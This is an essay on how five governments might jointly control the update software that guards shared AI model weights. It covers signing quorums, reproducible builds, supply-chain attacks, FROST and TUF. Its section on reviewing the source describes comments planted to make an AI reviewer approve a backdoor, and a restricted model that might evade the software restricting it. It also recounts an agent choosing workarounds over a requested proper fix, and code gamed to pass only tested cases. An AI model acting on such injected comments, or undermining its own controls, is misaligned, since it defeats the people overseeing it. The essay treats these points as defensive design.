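A rollup's security council is a working example of people with authority over software that enforces rules. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sorts rollups into stages, from Stage 0, where a few organisations have full control, to Stage 2, where the code does. It requires a Stage 1 council to have at least eight participants and a 75 per cent threshold, and counts several signing addresses that belong to one organisation as one participant. Upgrades started by anyone outside the council must give users at least seven days to withdraw their money first. In Stage 2 users have 30 days, and the council may intervene immediately only if the chain itself detects an error, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other.

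Few rollups meet these standards. Bankless reported that only eight of the 136 projects L2BEAT had reviewed under criteria revised in 2025 had reached Stage 1. The waiting periods also rely on users being able to take their money elsewhere if they dislike an upgrade, and D cannot withdraw its fifth of a model. The Stage 2 condition is easier to apply to jointly held weights. The members could let a small group disable a component immediately if two independent copies of the key service gave different answers to the same request, because every machine could check that evidence itself.

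L2BEAT's *Stages update* also describes a weakness in letting a small group act while a larger one can overrule it. On OP Mainnet, a rollup, a small group at the OP Foundation could switch off the public proof system if it had a bug. Only the foundation could then report results, and 10 of the council's 13 members had to agree within seven days to reverse a false one. The foundation could therefore switch off the proofs, bribe four council members to do nothing, report a false result, wait a week and take all the money. If reversal had required all 13 members, one bribe would have been enough. L2BEAT changed its criteria so that a system with this weakness no longer qualified as Stage 1.

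For the five members, this means that A must not be able to install a patch alone if reversing it takes four of them. A would refuse to reverse it, so A would need only one accomplice among the other four to keep it in place, and the real quorum would be two. If the patch allowed the weights to be copied, even an honest majority would be too late, because the copying would be done before it met.

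How much power a council should have depends on whether bugs or people are the greater danger. L2BEAT's *Stages Framework* (2025) notes that a Stage 2 rollup can still be very unsafe if its code is experimental, and that the safest stage depends on how likely a bug is and how likely an official is to be compromised. That is a fair argument for keeping a system easy to patch in its early years. It is weaker for weights than for money, because a council can sometimes recover stolen funds but not stolen weights.

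### Stricter rules with fewer votes

Most of the danger in an update comes from allowing something new, so the members might accept fewer signatures for an update that only adds restrictions. For this to be safe, the new version must not allow any action that the old one refused. A program can check this when the update only changes a number, such as lowering a limit on queries, but no program can check it for every possible change to the code.

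A safer design leaves the old check in place and adds the new one after it, so that an action goes ahead only if both approve. A dishonest author of the new check could then block actions but not permit any that the old check refuses, as long as the new check can only answer yes or no and has no access to the key, the weights or the network.

On 2 October 2026, the security council of Arbitrum, a large rollup, blocked the activation of new programs of a type called Stylus because it was worried about attacks that used AI. It left existing Stylus programs running, according to 채 (2026), in *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*. The council can also move funds. CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* describes how in April, after a theft from a service called KelpDAO, the council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of an address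 tied to the attacker. It has the technical means to do the same to any account.

The council again used an upgrade to redirect funds after an attack on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Liberal TR Haber's *Arbitrum Council Uses Upgrade Powers to Transfer Funds Linked to Binance Exploit* (2026). All holders of Arbitrum's token could vote on whether to release the frozen funds. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports 160.6 million tokens in favour, above the quorum of 150 million. Freezing funds quickly and releasing them slowly makes sense when the target is a thief.

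Updates that add restrictions are dangerous when the target is a member. A, B and C could add a check that refuses every query from D's ministries. Aarne and Petrie fear this kind of hostile majority in rules for chips. Requiring restrictions to apply equally to all members does not solve the problem, because a check that refuses queries in a language only D uses would formally apply to everyone. The three could also add a check that refuses all future updates, which would leave known flaws unfixed until the software expired and every machine stopped. Updates that restrict the update process itself should therefore never qualify for a lower vote threshold.

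A restriction can also be easier to impose than to lift. If adding a check takes three members and removing it takes four, A and B can keep it in place indefinitely after C changes its mind. L2BEAT met the same problem with emergency pauses. It now requires a pause by anyone outside the council to expire, and the same group must then wait before pausing again. Scroll, another rollup, had given a small group the power to pause it indefinitely. According to L2BEAT, Scroll then let a minority of its council end a pause, so that only a majority could keep the system shut. The members could apply both remedies to stricter rules, which would expire after a few weeks and which any two members could end sooner.

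### Ratchets

Some of these worries would disappear if the software limited what later updates could do. Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet, under which the rules on chips can only become more permissive. Owners could then accept the devices without fearing that a future majority would impose abusive demands. Designers could get nearly the same effect by never forcing anyone to update, since owners would install only the versions that gave them more freedom.

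The drawback is that nobody can make owners fix a security flaw or accept a new restriction when evidence of danger appears. Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet after a major AI incident, when governments might ban all large computations and then add exceptions for those they knew were safe. Even then, better algorithms could eventually make computations below the original limit dangerous.

Under a ratchet in the opposite direction, which joint custody seems to call for, permission to copy the weights could only shrink, so the members could never correct a rule that was too strict. If they had forbidden copying to new kinds of hardware, for example, they would lose the model when the old machines wore out.

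The weakest-path bound also applies to the ratchet. If four members can replace the software that contains the ratchet, they can remove it, so it restrains only groups of three or fewer. It is useful as a condition on the three-vote tier. To bind all five members, the ratchet would have to be in memory that no update can change. Petrie and Aarne accept that firm commitments about future updates need an unmodifiable part like this, and that such a part makes the system less able to adapt.

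A few projects have made their software impossible to update. The Defiant reports that Aztec, a rollup, gave up ownership of its main contract, so its deployers can no longer change it. Users who lose confidence can still withdraw their funds. If five governments froze their enforcement software like this, any flaw in it would remain until they shut the machines down.

### Who decides the tier

The quorum for an update should depend on which components it changes, not on how the submitter labels it. Suppose A submits a change to the program that reads approval requests and labels it "routine maintenance", but the change also makes the vote counter accept A's signature twice. If the machines take the quorum from the label, three busy members may approve it. Each machine can instead compare the hash of every component in the new release with the hash of the installed one, look up the changed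 components in a list, and apply the highest quorum listed for any of them. Changes to components missing from the list should need four votes, and so should changes to the list itself.

This works only if the engineers build the components separately, because any change to a single large program changes its hash. If the logging program and the vote counter share a library of date functions, a change to that library needs four votes, even if its author was only thinking of the logs. A second safeguard would let any single member move an update to the four-vote tier by objecting. This would be a small burden, because one objector could not block the update there. The machines cannot verify that nobody has objected, so this safeguard has to operate before the members sign.

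Treaty drafters have faced the same problem. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides a hard way and an easy way to change the treaty. The hard way is an amendment, which needs the votes of a majority of all member states with none against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. The easy way covers only changes to the annexes that are "of an administrative or technical nature" and any change to the lists of controlled chemicals. It excludes the rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another at short notice, and parts of the annex on confidentiality. The voting rules are in the main text, so a technical change cannot alter them. Likewise, a low-tier update should be unable to alter the vote counter.

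The treaty organisation's Executive Council, not the proposing state, checks whether a proposal qualifies as technical, and makes a recommendation within 90 days. If it recommends approval, the change passes unless a state objects within another 90 days, and takes effect 180 days after the states receive notice that it has passed. This simpler procedure can therefore take about a year even when nobody objects. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference of all the member states, which also decides whether it was technical.

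If consensus fails, the convention's voting rules let two-thirds of the states present decide whether a change to an annex is technical. That majority could therefore label a substantive change technical and pass it, although a single negative vote would have defeated it as an amendment. States would argue over a dishonest label for months, but a machine could install a mislabelled update in minutes.

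The easy procedure has been seriously tested at least once. The Conference of the States Parties' *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* records that in October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change to Schedule 1, the list of the most strictly controlled chemicals. The conference decided on the proposal itself, which happens under Article XV only when the silent procedure has not settled the matter.

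The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, draws a simpler line between substances it already covers and new ones. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 2* lets the parties adjust the limits on covered substances. If they cannot agree, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries covered by special rules and a majority of the other parties. The result binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By joining, a state has in effect approved any future limit on the listed substances, down to zero. Industrialised countries reached zero for CFCs, a group of ozone-depleting gases, in 1996, apart from essential uses.

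The parties have used both procedures for decades. The consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lists adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, and amendments at five. Any party may also adopt stricter measures than the protocol requires. The five members could safely adopt the same provision, since B could refuse all copying from the machines on its territory without changing the rules anywhere else.

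### Six updates sorted by tier

The table applies these rules to the five members, with four votes required for copying. It assumes that A is the operator, that three members may change a setting within an approved range, and that any one member may suspend copying temporarily.

| Proposed update | What it can reach | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the operators' monitoring screen | A separate computer with no access to the key or the decrypted weights | A alone |
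| Suspend all copying for two weeks | A switch that can only refuse copies, expires by itself and then stays unavailable to the same member for six months | Any one member |
| Cut every member's limit from 1 million to 800,000 queries a day | One setting, with an approved range of 500,000 to 2 million | Three of five |
| Fix a memory error in the program that reads approval requests, with the label "routine" | The memory of the code that counts votes | Four of five |
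| Refuse all queries from D's ministries, with the label "stricter rule" | One member's access to the model | Four of five, which D alone cannot block |
| Move the program that reads approval requests to the three-vote tier | The list that sets the quorum for each component | Four of five, because three members could otherwise rewrite the vote counter in the next update |

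## Tying the approved source code to the released program

Before four members approve a fix to the vote counter, each of them can compile the source code and compare hashes, so A cannot substitute a program built from different code. This works only if the members first agree on everything that goes into the compilation.

### What the members fix before anyone signs

The source code is only one input to the build. Dong (2020), who worked on the current build system of Bitcoin Core, points out in *Reproducible Builds* that people rarely think of the build tools and their environment as inputs too. Timestamps, folder names and compiler versions can all change the finished program, and with it the hash.

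In May 2021, people testing that build system got different hashes from the same source. Dong (dongcarl, 2021, *guix*) traced the cause to a build tool that processed files in no fixed order, so a standard library came out differently on different computers. Nobody had tampered with the software, and the builders' hashes matched once the tool sorted the files. Members would need to fix such accidental differences before the first real release, because engineers who see harmless mismatches every month will stop treating a mismatch as an alarm.

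Bitcoin Core's builders now use Guix, a package manager that recreates the same compiler and libraries on every computer. The hash of a particular Guix version fixes the whole set of tools. Bitcoin Core's *guix*, a proposal from February 2026, replaced that hash with a newer version's, and four reviewers approved it. A problem with the tools can also stop a release. In April 2026, a release candidate would not build until achow101 (2026), in *[31.x] Fix guix build and rc4*, restored modules that the older Guix version still needed. In the five-member system, changing the build tools should need four votes, since a compiler can alter any line of the vote counter.

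Settings and policy files matter as much as the program. The same program with a different settings file may allow twice as many queries, and its hash would not change. The members therefore need a single document, the release manifest, that covers all of these things. Suppose version 5 forbids a kind of retraining that version 4 allowed. Its manifest might look like this:

| Field | Entry for version 5 | Purpose |
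|---|---|---|
| System | Joint weight-control system of A to E, working machines | Stops anyone from reusing a signature made for a test system |
| Version number | 5 | Lets machines recognise an older release |
| Previous release | Hash of the version 4 manifest | Exposes two rival releases that both follow version 4 |
| Source code | Commit identifier and a SHA-256 hash of all the source files | Fixes the text that the reviewers read |
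| Build tools | Identifier of the Guix version | Gives every member the same compiler |
| Dependencies | Name, version and hash of each outside library | Stops a supplier from swapping a library after the review |
| Build instructions | Hash of the build script, with the type of machine it is for | Makes every member compile in the same way |
| Programs | One hash each for the vote counter, the key service and every other component | Lets members compare builds, and lets machines see which components changed and which quorum applies |
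| Measurements | The value that each type of hardware will record when it loads version 5 | Supplies the new entries for the allow-list |
| Settings | Hash of the starting values and the permitted ranges | Stops anyone from loosening a limit without a new vote |
| Policy | Hash of the rules file, including the ban on retraining | Ties the program to the rules the governments agreed |
| Signers | Hash of the list of members' public keys, with the quorum of four | Makes any change of signers part of what the members approve |
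| Dates | Installable from 15 March 2027, expires on 15 June 2027 | Sets the update lifetime |

The source code needs two entries because many projects identify a commit, a saved state of the source, by an older kind of hash called SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

Each member's signature should cover the whole table. If members signed the program and the settings separately, A could combine the program from version 5 with the settings from version 4, and every signature would still be valid. Signing one document is also less work. dongcarl's *guix* change of June 2021 put the hashes for all platforms into one list, partly because builders who kept their keys on smartcards had to approve a separate signature for each platform.

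### How Bitcoin Core's builders check a release

A thief who puts a back door into Bitcoin Core could steal money that nobody can recover, so the project's developers have worked on this problem for years. They publish every step of a release.

1. A maintainer runs a script that checks the version details and then creates a signed tag, a marker that points to one exact state of the source code.

2. Independent builders fetch the tagged source and compile it with Guix. Kaburu, in *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide*, who did this for version 31.0 in April 2026, gives four to eight hours for the Linux and Windows programs on an eight-core computer.

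3. Each builder signs a list of the resulting hashes and submits it to a public repository called guix.sigs. An automatic table then compares the new hashes with everybody else's.

4. When the Windows and macOS programs each have three matching signatures, the holders of the project's code-signing keys for those systems sign them. They publish these signatures as separate files.

5. The builders attach the published signatures to their own copies, hash everything again and sign a second list.

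6. After at least six people have compiled the release with matching results, the project combines their signatures into one file and publishes it with the programs.

In May 2026, Bitcoin Core's *Release Process* still required three matching builds before platform signing and six before publication. glozow, in *[doc] update release-process.md and backports section of CONTRIBUTING*, had raised the publication requirement from three. Six is a minimum, and according to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue*, the official programs are the matching output of dozens of independent builders.

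Steps 4 and 5 deal with a signature that the project needs from an outsider. In the log for version 31.0 (hebasto, 2026, *release*), the Windows signature comes from a certificate that is held by one company, Bitcoin Core Code Signing LLC, and expires in May 2027. The five members might face the same problem with a chip maker whose hardware accepts only firmware that the maker has signed, because the maker could then block any firmware update without having a vote. Two rounds of hashing would not remove this power, but they would let every member confirm that the chip maker added a signature to the approved program and changed nothing else.

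### What a matching build proves

If independent builders get the same hash, the published program came from the published source, and nobody altered it on the way. The builders' signatures don't show whether the source is safe. Bitcoin Magazine notes that checking correctness is the job of testing and code review.

The signatures also carry no authority. Anyone can ask to add a key to Bitcoin Core's list of builders, and people who have never written code for the project regularly sign. A builder's signature states only that the builder compiled the source code and got a particular hash. Users decide which builders to trust, and Bitcoin Core's *Download* page recommends that they choose a few and check for their signatures. The software never updates itself, so each user also decides whether to install a release.

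A match is also weaker evidence if all the builders use the same tools. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserts a back door into the programs it compiles, although their source code is clean. Builders who all use the same corrupted compiler will get the same corrupted program, and their hashes will match. Reproducible builds alone therefore don't rule out this attack, although Bitcoin Magazine calls them the antidote to it.

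A second, separately assembled set of tools is a better defence. In May 2026, 0xB10C compiled the main program of version 31.0 with Nix, a different package manager, and got exactly the hash of the official Guix build (*Matching Hashes*, 2026). An attacker would have had to corrupt both sets of tools in the same way. This match is limited evidence, because the build recipe replaces a few bytes with fixed values to make the hashes agree, and the AI agent that wrote the recipe had files from the official build to work from. A recipe that copies from the expected answer can match anything, including a program with a back door. I think at least one of the five members should keep a second set of tools. The people who write the recipe for those tools should not have the other members' compiled files.

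### When the builders are governments with votes

In the five-member system, the list of builders is closed, and machines count the signatures. The builders also decide whether to approve updates, so the members have to keep build attestations separate from approvals. D signs a build attestation to state that the source in the manifest produced the programs in the manifest, and signs an approval to agree that the machines should install them. D may oppose version 5 because it dislikes the ban on retraining, but still truthfully attest that A compiled the program honestly. The other members can use that attestation even though D votes no.

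Approval without a build is dangerous. Suppose the members require only two of them to compile a release before approving it. An attacker who controls those two members' build computers can replace the program with one that copies the weights out, and the other members will approve it because the source code they read is sound. The attacker needs to compromise only two members' computers, even though the quorum is four. Each approval should therefore count only if the same member has attested to its own build, so that four approvals always require four builds. This adds little work, since a build takes a few hours of computer time, much less than reviewing the source.

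The builds also need to be independent in practice. Kaburu's guide sets up the build computer from a file written by another Bitcoin Core contributor, so everyone who follows the guide relies on that file. If five governments hired the same contractor to run their builds, there would be only one independent build, despite the five signatures. Kaburu's guide also has builders copy their private key into the environment where they have just compiled the software. That may be acceptable for a volunteer, but a state's approval key should never be on the build computer, because a build runs a great deal of code from elsewhere. Bitcoin Core's tools already let builders copy only the list of hashes to another machine and sign it there.

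### CHAINIAC

*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) is the fullest academic design that joins these parts. The update system is designed to stay safe if any single person or machine fails.

Each developer has a separate key. When a release is ready, the developers check the source code and sign a single hash of the source, the compiled programs and a policy file, which lists the developers' public keys and the number of signatures a release needs. They send everything to servers called witnesses, which different organisations run. The witnesses check the developers' signatures, and some of them, the build verifiers, also compile the source and compare the result with the developers' compiled programs. If all the checks pass, the witnesses together produce one compact signature and add the release to a public log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before.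 Users' machines accept only releases from the log.

The log protects against a state that forces enough developers to sign a special version for one victim, a threat that matters to governments. The victim's machine would reject that version unless the witnesses had put it in the log, where everyone else could see it.

The witnesses have to agree on one history of the log. Nikitin and colleagues require at least 3f + 1 witnesses, where f is the number that may be dishonest, and all but f of them must sign. With five witnesses, one may be dishonest and four must sign. If only three had to sign, one dishonest witness could sign two rival versions of the log, and each could get three signatures, as with double-signed extensions. The four-of-five quorum used for updates therefore also suits the log.

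Nikitin and colleagues measured the computing time and extra data needed for software from Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Each witness used 5 to 30 minutes of processor time per package, nearly all of it on compiling. They measured the compiling time on 4 computers and extrapolated it to groups of up to 127. A witness took about 20 seconds to check a snapshot of the whole collection of about 52,000 packages, since it did not have to compile them again. Users downloaded 16 per cent more data when they checked for updates. These amounts would be trivial for five governments with one product.

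The reproducibility results are more worrying. Of the 127 packages that the team rebuilt, 20 gave a different hash from the one Debian published, including 8 of the 27 packages that every Debian system needs. If a mismatch stops the release, as it should, software with a similar record would rarely get through. The members would have to make their own software, and every library it uses, reproducible before they relied on the rule.

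CHAINIAC needs some changes for jointly held weights. Its developers choose the witnesses, and the witnesses do not judge whether a release is a good idea. In the five-member system, the members would take the developers' role, with four needed to approve a release, and each would also run a build verifier. A neutral state or a university could serve as an extra witness without a vote. It would need to see the source code, which Nikitin and colleagues suggest companies could show only to verifiers who sign non-disclosure agreements. The log could contain only hashes. A log helps less with weights than with ordinary software, because exposing a dishonest release does not recover stolen weights. The members would therefore need time to inspect a logged release before any machine installed it.

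### SolarWinds and xz

In 2020, SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors the networks of large organisations, sent its customers updates that contained a back door. Intruders, whom the American government later linked to Russian intelligence, had got into the computers on which SolarWinds compiled Orion. According to the security company CrowdStrike, a program they had planted there waited until a compilation began, swapped one source file for an altered one, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result with its own key, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

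The attack on xz, a free compression tool in most versions of Linux, took more patience. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a back door that affected remote logins on some Linux systems. The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test data, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive, the packaged copy of the source from which Linux distributions usually compile. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the back door in March 2024 because logins on his computer were taking about half a second longer than usual.

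| Check | Would SolarWinds have got past it? | Would xz have got past it? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's signature | Yes, SolarWinds signed the altered program | Yes, the attacker was a maintainer |
| Review of the source in the repository | Yes, the repository was clean | Probably, since few people examine test data |
| Approval by four members who compiled nothing | Yes | Yes |
| A separate build by each approving member | No, unless the intruders were also in the other members' build computers | Yes, if all the members compiled from the release archive; no, if they compiled from the repository and compared the result with the distributed program |
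| A public log of releases | Yes, but investigators would have had a permanent record | Yes, with the same benefit |

Separate builds would have been a strong defence against the SolarWinds attack. Whether they would have stopped the xz attack depends on what the manifest lists as "source code", which should always be the repository and never an archive packaged from it. Even then, a bolder Jia Tan, who was a maintainer, could have put the activating script in the repository too. Every member would then have compiled the same back door and got the same hash, and only someone reading the code carefully could have stopped it.

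An attack like this would probably reach the members through a library, because their own vote counter will get more attention than a compression tool somebody else wrote. Bitcoin Core's developers have removed outside libraries such as OpenSSL and MiniUPnP to reduce this risk. The members could also refuse any source that contains files people cannot read, and compile without test data.

### Who reads the source

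Review is the weakest of these steps, and no signature scheme can make up for what reviewers miss. Nikitin and colleagues acknowledge that even honest and competent developers will miss bugs, "let alone sophisticated backdoors masquerading as bugs".

Reading also takes time. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, an update that changes 2,000 lines takes one person ten hours, or fifty hours in total if one person in each of the five governments reads it. An AI system can write 2,000 lines in minutes. 0xB10C's experiment is a small example of how this can lead to unreviewed code. He had worked on the Nix build on and off for three years without a match, and another developer who tried in 2025 made little progress. He gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and went camping for the weekend. It produced the matching program in about 80 commits, which he says he has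 not reviewed. At one point the agent said the proper solution was a refactoring job of several days, which it was not going to do, and started on workarounds.

This was a hobby project, and he was open about its shortcomings. But a ministry with a deadline could easily do the same with an update to the enforcement software. An agent told to make the vote counter pass its tests might make it work only on the cases those tests cover. The members could limit each release to as many changed lines as the slowest member can read before the previous version expires. Urgent security fixes are usually short, so most would fit within this limit.

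Governments will want to use AI for the reading too, and the case is good for the smaller ones, because an AI reviewer could give D and E an opinion that does not come from A's experts. But that opinion is only independent if the members use different models. Suppose each member's human reviewers have a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain back door, and a member signs whenever its reviewers find nothing. If the five teams' errors are independent, at least four teams miss the back door, and so let it through, 3.1 per cent of the time. If all five members switch to the same AI model, which misses it only 10 per cent of the time, each member has a much better reviewer, but the back door gets through 10 per cent of the time because all five miss it together. Five such models with independent errors would let it through about 0.05 per cent of the time. Real models learn from much the same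 data, so their errors would overlap and the true figure would be higher.

These numbers make the shared model look better than it is, because they don't account for an attacker. Anyone who can use the same model can test a back door on it in private and revise the code until the model no longer detects the back door. An attacker can also add comments to the code instructing an AI reviewer to approve it.

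The jointly held model is the worst choice of reviewer, even though it may be the most capable model that D or E can use. If training has given it any tendency to get around restrictions, that tendency could do the most harm in a review of the software that restricts it. A member could also exploit the model even if it has no such tendency. If A supplied part of the training data, it could have taught the model to overlook a certain kind of flaw, and so mislead all five members at once. For the same reasons, the members should not use the model to write the enforcement software.

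Reviewers could still let an AI model read the code, provided that they treat its warnings and clean reports differently. An engineer can check a reported flaw by looking at the lines in question, but can check a clean report only by reading all the code. A warning from any AI reviewer should therefore delay a signature until a person has looked into it, and a clean report should never replace a human reader.

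AI-written work is easier to accept when it comes with a mathematical proof that a small, well-understood program can check. An AI system might prove, for example, that the vote counter never approves a copy of the weights without four valid signatures. The members would not have to trust the AI system or read the proof, but they would have to closely read the statement it proves, which may be only a page long. The statement in this example would also be true of a counter that accepts A's signature four times.

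## Signing a release with several members' keys

Once four members have built version 5 and compared hashes, they have to tell 1,000 machines that they approve it. With a multi-signature, each member signs the release manifest with its own private key, and every machine holds all five public keys and counts the valid signatures. With a threshold signature, the members hold shares of one private key, and any four of them can together make one signature, which a machine checks against one public key. In both schemes, a forger needs the keys or shares of four members.

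### How FROST makes one signature from four shares

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024; RFC 9591) specifies a threshold scheme, FROST, for the Internet Research Task Force. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, whose arithmetic is simple enough for several signers to add up their contributions.

The private key is a large number s. To split it with a quorum of four, someone picks a random polynomial f of degree three whose value at zero is s, and gives member i the share f(i). It takes four points to determine such a polynomial. Suppose f(x) = 7 + 2x + x² + x³, so the key is 7. A gets f(1) = 11, B gets 23, C gets 49, D gets 95 and E gets 167. A, B, C and D can recover the key by multiplying their shares by 4, −6, 4 and −1 and adding the results: 44 − 138 + 196 − 95 = 7. These multipliers, written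 λ below, depend only on which members take part. Real keys have about 76 digits, and the members calculate with remainders, so three shares reveal nothing about s.

FROST signs in two rounds and never reconstructs s. Its public key is PK = s·G, where G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

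1. Each signer i picks two random numbers, u and v, for this signature only. It keeps them secret and sends U = u·G and V = v·G to a coordinator, which can be any member's computer.

2. The coordinator sends every signer the manifest m and the full list of U and V values. Each signer hashes PK, m, the list and its own number to get r. It then adds up U + r·V for all the signers to get a point R, and hashes R, PK and m to get a number c. Finally it sends back its partial signature, z = u + r·v + c·λ·f(i).

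3. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures. The total Z and the point R form the finished signature.

A machine accepts the signature if Z·G = R + c·PK. This holds because the λ·f(i) terms add up to s, so Z equals the signers' combined one-time numbers plus c·s, just as if a single signer with the whole key had computed it. One version of FROST produces signatures that pass the standard check for Ed25519, a widely used signature type, so the machines need no special software. The value r ties each signer's contribution to one manifest and one group of signers, which stops an attacker from combining pieces of different signing sessions into a forgery.

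The coordinator learns no secrets, and Connolly and colleagues say that signatures stay unforgeable even if the coordinator conspires with three of the members. But if a signer reuses its one-time numbers, the other participants may be able to calculate its key share. An engineer could accidentally cause this reuse by restoring a signing device from a backup between the two rounds.

The simplest way to split the key is for a dealer to generate s, hand out the shares and delete the original. If A is the dealer and keeps a copy, A can sign updates alone for as long as the key lasts. The members can avoid a dealer by using distributed key generation. Each member splits its own random number among all five, then adds up the pieces it receives to get its share. The key is the sum of the five random numbers, and no one ever holds it. RFC 9591 leaves this procedure to other documents.

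### Why governments should count separate signatures

Suppose version 6 contains a back door and carries a valid approval. If the members used a multi-signature, everyone can see that A, B, C and D signed. A FROST signature looks the same whichever four members made it, so E cannot prove that it took no part, and the other four can all deny signing. The coordinator can check each partial signature against that member's public share and could keep a log, but four conspirators would use their own coordinator and keep no log.

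Separate signatures cannot prove that a member has not also signed something else, but they narrow the search for members who have. If four members approve version 5 and three extend version 4, a multi-signature shows which members signed both, while a threshold signature leaves all five members as suspects.

The machines must also identify who signed, because an approval counts only if the same member has attested to its own build. A FROST signature doesn't show which members signed. FROST also makes quorums less flexible because the degree of its polynomial sets the quorum, so a three-vote tier for settings would need a second key with its own shares. With a multi-signature, the machines can use the same five public keys and require a different number of signatures.

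A multi-signature is easier to collect than a FROST signature. B can sign on Monday and E on Thursday, each in its own vault, and someone carries one file in and one file out each time. With FROST, the same four members have to take part in both rounds. Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that any participant can stall the process by sending a malformed share or none at all. The coordinator can identify a bad share, but the application has to detect a signer that doesn't respond, and the group must then start again without that signer. A separate protocol, ROAST, can be wrapped around FROST to keep signing going despite these failures.

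With a threshold signature, the machine checks only one signature, so it has no vote counter that a malicious update could alter to accept A's signature twice. A threshold signature also suits chips that accept only one public key in their start-up code. Its smaller size is a less important advantage. One Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes and four take 256, a difference that matters on a blockchain that charges for space but is negligible beside a program of many megabytes.

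Members can issue new shares of the same key without changing anything on the machines, but the old shares keep working unless their holders delete them, and nobody can prove a deletion. If four former officials kept theirs, they could still sign an update. With a multi-signature, a member's old key stops working once the machines have the new list of keys.

A multi-signature among the members, with threshold signatures inside each government, is therefore the better choice. D could split its signing key among three officials and require any two of them to sign. A thief would have to steal two officials' shares to forge D's signature. The machines would receive one ordinary signature from D, and D would be accountable for it regardless of which two officials signed.

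### The Update Framework

A machine that only counts signatures will accept version 3 as readily as version 5, because both carry four valid signatures. The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification that addresses this and similar problems. Its developers began work in late 2009, after two of them had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and quorum. The last column of the table lists proposed quorums for the five members.

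| Role | What it signs | Where its keys stay | Attack it stops | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and quorum of every role | Offline | A thief goes on using a stolen key after the members have replaced it | 4 of 5 |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | Offline | Someone supplies a file that the members never approved | 4 of 5 |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline | Someone combines files from different releases | 3 of 5 |
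| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, renewed every few days | Online | Someone hides a new release by sending old documents again | 2 of 5 |

The main part of the root file for the five members might look like this. In a real file, each key name would be the hash of a public key, and the file would also list the keys themselves.

```json
{
  "_type": "root",
  "spec_version": "1.0.0",
  "version": 1,
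  "expires": "2028-03-15T00:00:00Z",
  "roles": {
    "root": {
      "keyids": ["A-root", "B-root", "C-root", "D-root", "E-root"],
      "threshold": 4
    },
    "targets": {
      "keyids": ["A-release", "B-release", "C-release", "D-release", "E-release"],
      "threshold": 4
    },
    "snapshot": {
      "keyids": ["A-snap", "B-snap", "C-snap", "D-snap", "E-snap"],
      "threshold": 3
    },
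    "timestamp": {
      "keyids": ["A-time", "B-time", "C-time", "D-time", "E-time"],
      "threshold": 2
    }
  }
}
```

Members approve version 5 by signing a targets file that gives the size and hash of its release manifest. D opposes version 5's ban on retraining, so the file has only the other four members' signatures. The hashes and signatures here are invented and shortened.

```json
{
  "signatures": [
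    {"keyid": "A-release", "sig": "5f0c..."},
    {"keyid": "B-release", "sig": "91ae..."},
    {"keyid": "C-release", "sig": "07d2..."},
    {"keyid": "E-release", "sig": "c83b..."}
  ],
  "signed": {
    "_type": "targets",
    "spec_version": "1.0.0",
    "version": 5,
    "expires": "2027-06-15T00:00:00Z",
    "targets": {
      "release/manifest-5.json": {
        "length": 6120,
        "hashes": {"sha256": "3be9..."}
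      }
    },
    "delegations": {
      "roles": [
        {
          "name": "settings",
          "keyids": ["A-set", "B-set", "C-set", "D-set", "E-set"],
          "threshold": 3,
          "paths": ["settings/*"],
          "terminating": true
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The last block is a delegation that lets three members approve files in the settings folder only. This fits the tier for small adjustments, which requires fewer votes. The machine looks in the four-vote file first, so four members can always override a setting that three have chosen. TUF checks only who signed the settings file, so the enforcement software still has to check that each value is within its permitted range.

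A machine looking for an update reads the root file first, then the timestamp, snapshot and targets files, and finally downloads the manifest. At each step it checks the signatures, expiry date and version number, and it refuses any file older than one it has already seen. It counts each key only once, even if that key has signed several times. But TUF counts keys rather than governments, so if A got two of its keys onto the release list, A would have two votes. The root file sets the quorum for releases, so under the weakest-path rule it needs at least four signatures itself.

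The timestamp keys are the easiest to steal, because they sit on computers that sign automatically. According to The Update Framework's *Security*, the theft of such keys should not put users at immediate risk. A thief with enough timestamp keys could not install anything, but could hide a new release until the old snapshot or targets file expired, or use an enormous version number so that every later timestamp looked out of date. The members would recover by listing new timestamp keys in the root file, which makes the machines discard their stored timestamp and snapshot.

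If one member, A, ran the only timestamp computer, A could block every update by switching it off, because machines abandon an update if the timestamp has expired. A would then have the veto that the quorum was meant to deny it. If five members each ran a timestamp computer, with a quorum of two, four of them would have to switch theirs off to block updates.

TUF is designed to stop an attacker from interfering with updates that the user wants. In the joint system, the attacker may be the site's own operator, who prefers the old version. When a machine cannot get an update, TUF reports the problem and leaves the response to the software that uses TUF. A could have its machines ignore the report and keep running version 4, so the members still need the update lifetime.

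### Keeping the keys in hardware, with witnesses

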